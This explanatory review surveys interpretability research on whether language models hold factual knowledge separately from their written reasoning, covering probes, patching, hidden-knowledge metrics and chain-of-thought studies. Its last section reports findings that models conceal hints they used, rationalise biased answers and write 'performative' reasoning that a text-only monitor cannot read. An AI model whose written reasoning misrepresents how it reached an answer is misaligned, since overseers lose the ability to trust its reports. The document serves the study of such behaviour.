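# Can interpretability find knowledge in language models that is separable from their verbal reasoning?

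## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Training on a very large amount of writing enables it to state many facts. Sometimes it writes out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. At other times it answers immediately, using computation that never appears as text. Interpretability research studies this internal computation by measuring and altering the numbers inside the model. The question is whether its methods can find the parts of a model that carry knowledge, and whether those parts work independently of the model's reasoning in words.

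### One fact on its way through a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The value of that vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

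Each layer does its work in two steps. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, through several "heads" that run in parallel and draw on different earlier positions. A feed-forward block (most papers write "MLP") then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their results to what was already there:

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + \sum_h a_h + m$$

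Here $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the prediction depends only on that vector. Any information about France that the model uses in its prediction must therefore reach the position of the word "is" by the end of the last layer.

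*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traces how GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model that is easy to analyse, recalls capital cities. The study used 15 countries in 15 wordings, for 225 prompts in all. Around layer 9 the name of the country became visible in the residual stream at the last position, and at layer 10 the name of the capital overtook it. Two attention heads carried most of the information from "France" to the end of the prompt. A feed-forward block then added a vector that pushed the stream towards "Paris", much as if the model had applied a function get_capital(X) to the country. However, one of the two heads could also turn countries into capitals by itself, so the two steps were not fully separate. The largest model in the study was Llama-2 7B, so the details may not hold for current systems.

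Much of the literature describes the process differently. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises this other account, in which early feed-forward blocks load facts about France onto the "France" token, and attention later retrieves the one that the prompt requires. The two accounts place the step from France to Paris at different tokens, so there is no single agreed answer to where the fact is, even for the simplest example in the field.

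### Stored in weights or carried in a hidden state

The question is ambiguous partly because a "component" that carries knowledge could be either a set of weights that stores a fact or a direction in the hidden states that carries the fact during one run. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they are the same for every prompt. Facts that a model can use because training stored them in its weights are its parametric knowledge. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews studies that treat feed-forward weights as a store of this kind, in which a key such as "France" retrieves a value such as "Paris". Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular prompt. Researchers look in them for directions, which are vectors in the space of hidden states that stand for a concept or property.

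A fact can be in a model's hidden states without being in its weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes an experiment with the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" The name comes from the prompt, so training could not have stored this fact in the weights. The experimenters ran the same prompt with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper", then copied hidden states from the Pepper run into the Rocky run. Copying the state at the word "dog" in the question had no effect at any layer, but copying the state at the name fully restored "Pepper" at every layer before the late ones.

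A model's weights can also hold a trace of a fact that its answers don't reveal. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model trained on one new fact after another could no longer answer any questions about some of them. When the training consisted of repeated statements, those lost facts still kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability that the original training had given them.

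A researcher who decodes "Paris" from a hidden state has not learned which weights put it there. A successful edit to the weights does not show where the fact was stored either. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work because it affects a stage that recall has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored.

### Three ways to depend on language

"Separable from verbal reasoning" is just as ambiguous, because a model's use of a fact might depend on a written chain of thought, on an internal format tied to words, or on a particular natural language such as English.

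Independence from writing is the easiest to illustrate. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" poses a two-hop question, which requires two facts linked by an unstated bridge entity, in this case Texas. *MicroLens* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues found an internal representation of Texas in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer became Sacramento, so the model had used a step that it never wrote down.

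A correct answer with no written steps does not prove that the model took those steps internally. *MicroLens* looked for an intermediate step, from a city to its state or country and then to the capital, in a small open model, Gemma-3-4B-it. For American cities, the state became readable before the capital in 92% of cases (median layer 23 versus 27, out of 34). But for cities elsewhere, the capital was readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as one would expect if the model had simply memorised which capital goes with which city.

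The Dallas example also doesn't show what form the unwritten "Texas" takes inside the model. The J-lens, which produced those percentages, finds the words that a hidden state disposes the model to say, so "Texas" may well be something close to an unspoken word. Not everything in a model has that form. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a model still spoke fluently and parsed its input after the researchers suppressed its word-tied representations, although it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The model's fluency doesn't show whether its stored facts also survived.

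Each kind of dependence could occur alone, as some invented cases show:

- **Writing only.** A model cannot join two facts until it has written down the bridge entity. It manages this equally well in any language, and it holds each fact in a form that no word-based readout can detect.
- **Inner words only.** A model answers the Dallas question at once, through an internal state tied to the English word "Texas", and it uses that same state when the prompt is in Korean. The state is language-neutral in the sense that matters here: the model uses it in the same way whichever natural language the prompt is in.
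- **One natural language only.** A model has read about a village's patron saint in Portuguese and nowhere else. It names the saint immediately in Portuguese, through nothing that resembles an inner word, and draws a blank in English.

Real models are probably messier than any of these cases. But because the cases are coherent, evidence of independence in one respect does not carry over to the others. For example, an experiment that rules out written reasoning may provide no evidence about Portuguese.

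### Probes, patching and ablation

Nearly all the evidence comes from three techniques.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the sentence the model has just read is true. Its only input is the hidden-state vector, not the sentence itself. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the vector contains information about the property.

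Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run and lets the computation continue. If copying a state from a prompt about Italy into a run on a prompt about France changes the answer to "Rome", then the state at that layer and position helped produce the answer.

In ablation, the researcher removes or zeroes a neuron, a weight or a direction and measures what the model can no longer do. It is the least precise of the techniques because it may also damage abilities the researcher did not mean to affect.

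### Four working tests

**Reading.** The information must be there to decode. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives this idea an exact form. Let $Z$ be the property and $h$ the hidden state. The information that $h$ bears about $Z$ is the drop in uncertainty about $Z$ that comes from knowing $h$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

A probe's expected prediction loss $L$ (its cross-entropy) can never be smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once $h$ is known, so $I(Z;h) \geq H(Z) - L$. A good probe therefore establishes a minimum amount of information about $Z$ in $h$. A bad probe doesn't show that the information is missing, since a better probe might exist. The test fails when no reasonable probe beats chance on new facts, but that failure is weaker evidence than a success would be.

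A probe can also seem to succeed when it has picked up something that only coincides with truth in the data. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their own earlier work testing the probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", where accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Some training on other negated sentences did not fix the problem.

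**Use.** A hidden state can contain information that no later part of the model uses. A component passes this test only if changing it changes the model's answers in the expected way. Harding gives a referee's example of a model that must choose a verb after "the man with the children". The model initially puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information about singular and plural leaves it at 50% each, the model was using that information. If the output shifts to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model has got worse, but the change isn't evidence that it was using the information about number.

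As a control, Harding also requires the intervention to leave information about other properties roughly unchanged. Researchers can check this with further probes, but only for the properties they think of, so the control is never complete. The use test fails if the answers don't change, or if they change in ways unrelated to the fact.

The **removal** test checks for separability directly. The researcher removes the component and measures the model's recall of stored facts and its verbal reasoning over material in the prompt. The reasoning task can be a puzzle about made-up creatures, which can't be solved from memory. The component passes if recall collapses while reasoning survives, or the reverse, and fails if both decline together. Finding one component that affects only recall and another that affects only reasoning is stronger evidence than finding just one of them. Neurologists apply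 the same logic to patients who lose language or memory.

If removing part of a model reduces neither recall nor verbal reasoning, the result is hard to interpret, because models have more than one way to retrieve a fact. For most of the facts that Hochman and colleagues examined in two open models, they found at least one alternative set of layers that was enough to retrieve the fact. Removing one set may therefore leave recall intact even if the model normally uses that set. A fall in recall is also ambiguous, because the weights can keep traces of facts that the model no longer gives in its answers. No experiment is likely to show a perfectly clean separation, since reasoning in words requires at least knowing what the words mean, so the measure is how much more the removal damages one ability than the other.

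The component must be **portable**, meaning that it still does its job when the wording or language changes. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. A component fails this test if it supports only the shorter sentence, or if it works in English but not in Turkish. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also cites research in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A". A component might therefore hold only a one-way association, which is less than most people would mean by a fact.

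### What the philosophers would demand

Whether passing these tests would show that a model represents, believes or knows something depends on what those words require. The least demanding view is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that probes are directly relevant to theories of this kind. Under such a theory, passing the reading test is nearly sufficient to show that a model represents something.

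Most theorists require more than that. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a representation's function depends partly on the downstream systems that consume it, which makes the use test relevant. Harding requires both information and use, and also requires that the state be capable of *mis*representing, a condition that none of the four tests includes. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because a hidden state misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Changing only that state, so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, should then improve the model's judgment.

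Philosophers disagree about whether this condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, because anything that tags claims as true or false can obviously tag them wrongly. Their reply seems right for factual knowledge, since we need no extra theory to say that a state encoding Sydney as the capital of Australia is mistaken.

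Belief has its own requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four, each a matter of degree:

- *Accuracy* is the reading test, applied to facts on which the model ought to be right.
- *Coherence* covers the part of portability that concerns wording, and adds logic. What one decodes for "Paris is in France" should fit with what one decodes for its negation, and the method should also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
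- *Uniformity* stretches portability from wordings to subject matter, so that one decoding method serves for cities, numbers and plants alike. The evidence they cite is mildly discouraging: Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.
- *Use* is the use test.

They require all four because each is too easy to satisfy alone. A probe built on coherence, for example, could just as well have found "most Westerners believe this". They also answer the objection that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They say this argument wrongly infers how a system works from what it was trained to achieve. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains.

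The four requirements for belief concern only a general tag for "true", not individual facts such as the link between France and Paris. A model might have many such links and no general tag. The requirements also don't say that a belief must be removable, so a belief could meet all four while being completely entangled with the mechanisms of verbal reasoning.

Fierro and colleagues collect five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and adapt each to language models. The last column gives the working tests that come closest to each definition.

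| Definition | A model knows a true claim if… | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | it is confident of the claim and of all that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it | Portability, in a very strict form |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | it is confident of the claim, and there is a rationale or a training source to back it | None of the four |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | the claim is in its "knowledge bank" | Reading and, if the bank is a separate module, removal |
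| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | it is confident of the claim only because it aims at truth | Use, where it can tell recall from guessing |
| Predictive success (Austin) | its confidence in the claim probably leads to other correct and relevant beliefs | Portability, among relevant facts only |

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Under the strict true-belief definition, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers contradict the claim. Under the predictive definition it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. It also does under the justification definition, because it could explain step by step why a platypus counts as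 a mammal.

That last verdict is awkward for anyone looking for knowledge apart from verbal reasoning, because the written reasoning supplied the justification. Tracing the belief to a training document that states the fact could also justify it, but that takes a separate investigation. Without either justification, a fact that a probe finds in a model that has written no reasoning would not count as knowledge on this definition, however reliably the probe finds it.

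Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. Most respondents in both groups agreed with the virtue definition (62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists). But 84% of the philosophers disagreed with the knowledge bank definition, which comes closest to describing a separable component. Respondents were judging what "know" should mean, so their answers are not evidence about what a model contains. They do suggest that finding a knowledge bank would not persuade many philosophers that the model knows anything. At the time of the survey, Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had identified such a bank.

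Experimenters have mostly settled for a less demanding definition of knowledge that they can compute. For example, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows that Paris is the capital of France by how often a score taken from the model ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones.

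## Reading facts from hidden states that the model does not state

Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the score that ranks a model's answers can come from its output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states. If the probe ranks the answers better, they say the model has hidden knowledge, meaning it carries information about the right answer that its outputs do not express. Much of the evidence that models hold unstated facts takes this form, so that evidence depends on how the probe works.

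### How a probe learns to recognise right answers

*LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical recipe. For each question, the researcher takes one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably a mistake that the model itself made. The model reads the question followed by one of the answers, and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token in every layer. For each layer, a logistic regression then learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn a hidden state $h$ into a probability that the answer is correct:

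$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along that direction. The researcher uses a second set of questions to choose the best layer and a third set to test the probe, because choosing the layer on the test questions would inflate the score. A common measure of success is AUC, the chance that a random correct example scores higher than a random incorrect one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

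### Truth probes and their failures

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a truth probe without telling it which answers were right. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and had the model read each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They subtracted the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect which word came last. The probe then gave each pair two probabilities, $p^+$ that "Yes" is true and $p^-$ that "No" is true, and learned to keep this loss small:

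$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The other term stops the probe from making the bracket small by assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. The loss does not distinguish true from false, so the experimenters reported whichever labelling of the two groups gave higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained much information that the probe trained without labels missed. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's accuracy. The prefix had little effect on the outputs of most other models,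 so this is a test on one model. Most of the datasets asked about text in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive, so they did little to test stored facts.

A probe like this can detect the wrong property. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two sets of states, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

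Other researchers trained probes on labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark mapped the directions that separate true statements from false ones. Orgad and colleagues probed the answer tokens. They found that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one, according to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026). *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar result from two probes, one trained to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was consistently more accurate than the model's own choices, and the second was often over 90% accurate. The same hidden states can apparently carry both the right answer and the wrong one that the model is about to give.

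Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the method of Burns and colleagues and the probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained on labelled data. They found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". For example, accuracy fell sharply on negated sentences.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* avoids part of this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, including paraphrases, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. For a scoring method $S$, the knowledge score is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

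$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The full score $K$ averages $K_q$ over different phrasings of the question. Here is an invented example for "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
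| Canberra, ACT | Yes | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six correct-wrong pairs. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth, and "Canberra, ACT" above only Perth, so $K = 3/6 = 0.5$. The probe score ranks "Canberra" above all three wrong answers and "Canberra, ACT" above two, so $K = 5/6 \approx 0.83$. The relative gap is $(0.83 - 0.5)/0.5$, or about 67%. Neither score reaches $K = 1$, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as perfect knowledge.

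The experimenters ran the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions covered four relations: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. For each one, the experimenters collected the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled 1,000 more at random. They added the true answer by hand whenever the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, sorted the answers into right and wrong. Manual checks found it more than 99% accurate, although about 9% of the answers it accepted on the manufacturer questions were wrong.

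The experimenters compared the probe with three scores based on the model's outputs. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second was the same probability adjusted for length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer correct.

The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its average relative lead over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so a model can verify, when asked, some of the answers it fails to generate.

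One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Output probability ranked the correct candidate higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

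In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. In 7.2% of all questions, the model also never generated a paraphrase of the right answer and assigned the true answer a probability below 0.01. Luck is unlikely to explain much of this, since the study's counts imply an average of more than 200 different candidates per spouse question, though some questions had far fewer.

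Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the true answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%, so the probe would still have ranked a wrong answer first for most questions.

### Did the probe learn the facts itself?

If the probe had learned who married whom during its own training, its success would not be evidence of what the model knows. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other. Halving the training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 barely changed the probe's performance, and we would expect a larger drop if the probe relied on facts it learned in training.

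They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. The correct example was the model's top answer, and the incorrect one was a mistake the model made on the same question when sampled more randomly. A probe trained instead on right answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones may detect only whether a question is familiar to the model. This choice also makes the 9% more convincing. Because every correct training example was the model's top answer, a probe that had learned only which answers the model is likely to give should have ranked an answer the model never generates near the bottom.

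The standard way to check whether a probe is just memorising labels is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The experimenter trains the same probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word in the vocabulary. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real labels, its success on the real task may come from its capacity to memorise. *Inside-Out* reports no control task, but this is probably a small omission because it tests the probe on new facts. Memorising random labels for one set of marriages would not help the probe predict the labels for another set, so this test already rules out most memorisation.

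A control task cannot rule out that the probe reads some real pattern other than the fact. In the Volvo example, both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which is in the question, and no wrong answer does. A score that gave higher values to answers repeating a word from the question would have achieved the same perfect $K$.

### Simpler explanations of the gap

Villuri and colleagues argue that a probe should be compared with what can be predicted without looking inside the model. They asked small models to write conclusions to logic problems and tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted this better than the probe did (AUC 0.947 versus 0.818 under the stricter grading). When the models failed, they tended to write fragments, which a reader could recognize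 from the text alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that had to pick a correct answer out of four. The probe succeeded on 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance, but a selector that used only surface features succeeded on 35.

This is less of a concern for *Inside-Out*, because its candidates are mostly short names and rarely fragments. Still, the study doesn't include a comparison with surface features, and the Volvo question suggests that one would have been useful.

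Villuri and colleagues also show how a gap between probe and output can arise when the information is not hidden. They tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model output "yes" for all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.89, but the "yes" score was higher for every conclusion. Moving the cut-off by a single fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

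A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on how answers score relative to one another, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it. P(True) is also close to the "yes" minus "no" difference, and the probe beat it everywhere. However, the P(True) prompt asked for the letter "A" if the answer was correct and "B" if it was not. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can make a model's verdicts unreliable. With one arrangement of letters, the AUC of a 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03, which means its verdicts were almost perfectly reversed. P(True) outperformed the other output-based scores, so the letters cannot have affected it that badly, but a prompt that used words instead might have narrowed the gap between P(True) and the probe.

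The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat *every* score that could be computed from the outputs, but the experimenters tried only three. A better output score might narrow the gap, and a better probe might widen it, since they tried only one kind. Nobody knows how close the measured 40% gap is to the gap between the best possible scores. The logic tasks don't answer this question either, because working out whether a conclusion follows is different from recalling who wrote a book.

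### Does a better ranking amount to knowing?

In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct, "Volvo" 8.0% and "BMW Group" 6.5%. The ranking is perfect, but a probe with a 50% cut-off would have rejected every candidate. $K$ measures only whether the order is right, so small margins don't lower it.

The ranking is also a form of recognition. Someone who picks the right name from a list might not have been able to think of it without the list, and we would hesitate to say they knew it all along.

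Levinstein and Herrmann argue more broadly that the kinds of probes they examined are unlikely, for conceptual reasons, to find beliefs in language models, even if the models have them. Other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", can fit the labelled examples, or stay consistent across negation, as well as truth does.

Several replies address this problem, but none removes it entirely. Burns and colleagues expected few features in a model to be as consistent across negation as truth is, but this is an empirical assumption that could be wrong. *Inside-Out* compares only answers to the same question, so a probe can't score better by detecting easy questions or general confidence. The probe could still be detecting what people commonly say rather than what is true. These hardly differ for an obscure marriage, since almost nobody says anything false about it, but they do differ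 for popular misconceptions.

Levinstein and Herrmann criticise existing probes, but their criticism does not rule out a better one. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the work, calls the arguments against language models having beliefs misguided. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what the models do.

*Inside-Out* passes the reading test but attempts none of the other working tests. The experimenters did not alter the hidden states along the probe's direction to see whether the model's answers changed, so there is no evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. They also used only one phrasing per question, to save computing time, so portability is untested.

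The result also does not show that the knowledge is independent of language, because the probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed a question and a candidate answer that the experimenter supplies in English. That state might hold a nonverbal link between a bus and its maker, or something close to an unspoken "correct", and $K$ would be the same in both cases. The experiment does show that a model can register the right answer without writing any reasoning, but it provides no evidence about how the model represents the fact or whether the result would hold in Korean.

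### Storage or recall

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these cases without looking inside any model. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original article's text up to the point where the answer appears. It counted as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the object of the fact and asked for its subject.

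The strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 26–34% of them. Rarity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones, but it could directly recall only 84.6% and 63.3% of these. Nearly every model also did worse on reverse questions, but this disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. This fits with *Inside-Out*, which found that models can recognise answers they don't produce.

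In Google's Gemma3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Many of the wrong answers in *Inside-Out*, whose models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, may therefore be about facts the models had not stored.

In the test for storage, the passage before the answer could help a model guess it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but a high storage rate may still include some facts that the model inferred correctly. They also suggest that hidden knowledge might be ordinary knowledge that needs the right prompt. This is a fair challenge to the claim that a model cannot generate some facts it knows, because all 1,000 samples for a question came from the same prompt and the model wrote no reasoning before answering.

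### What a chain of thought recovers

In the same study, letting reasoning models reason in writing recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. If the models were mostly inferring the answers from other facts, one might expect a smaller difference, especially since each question needed only one fact.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why this happens. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and asked them 1,000 questions on the four relations from *Inside-Out* and 1,000 from another benchmark, SimpleQA-Verified. Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in 100 attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, this share nearly doubled in some comparisons. Reasoning did not help more on multi-step questions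 than on simple ones, although few of the questions were multi-step.

Part of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. The experimenters replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the four relations. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter, and this computation is not verbal reasoning in any obvious sense. But filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and very long filler reduced accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified.

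Most of the benefit of reasoning came from recalling related facts. The experimenters extracted the facts from the written reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain, while filler of similar length did not. For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal only when it was given a list of the other nine.

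Even if a fact is stored separately from verbal reasoning, the model may need to write something before it can recall the fact, and that text may not look much like reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that the right text for this purpose is whatever helps the model recall the fact, whether or not a person could follow it. The study also found that models are not good at producing such text by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve this.

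A model that depends on writing to retrieve an answer may recall false facts along the way. On the questions about the four relations, *Thinking to Recall* found that 71.1% of reasoning texts with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which would inflate the difference. But a smaller difference remained when the experimenters compared attempts at the same question, so what the model writes probably does affect which answer it retrieves.

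## Reading the answer before the written reasoning reaches it

Writing can help a model retrieve a fact, but a model may also keep writing long after its answer is fixed. In that case the answer came from computation that the text does not record, and researchers should be able to find the answer in the hidden states before it appears in the text.

Experiments on the text alone gave the first reasons to suspect that models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reviews several of them. Turpin and colleagues found that models wrote convincing justifications for answers that a bias in the prompt had produced. Chen and colleagues put hints into benchmark questions and found that models that used a hint disclosed it less than 20% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models leaned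 systematically towards yes or no on pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", then argued for whichever answer they had given. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that larger models sometimes ignored the changes. These studies show that written reasoning can omit what led to the answer, but they don't show when the answer formed.

### Three ways to read an unfinished chain of thought

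In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Both are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

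The experimenters cut each chain of thought off at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer from what came before the cut. The first, an attention probe, takes the hidden states of all the tokens so far at one layer, learns how much weight to give each, and turns the weighted combination into a probability for each option. The second, forced answering, ends the reasoning at the cut, makes the model start its answer, and compares the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. The third uses another model (Gemini-2.5-Flash) as a monitor, which reads only the text up to the cut and names the option the first model seems likely to choose, or none if the text gives no clear sign.

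All three methods predict what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is right.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not do so until later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started near chance for R1 and improved at about the same rate, which suggests that the model was finding the answer as it wrote.

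To put a number on this, the experimenters compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the course of the text:

$$\text{performativity} = \left|\,\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the slope of the accuracy curve, and the experimenters averaged the difference between the two methods' slopes over the whole text. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily by 10 percentage points from beginning to end and the monitor's by 50, the result would be 0.4. A result near 0 means each new stretch of text helped both methods equally.

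| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

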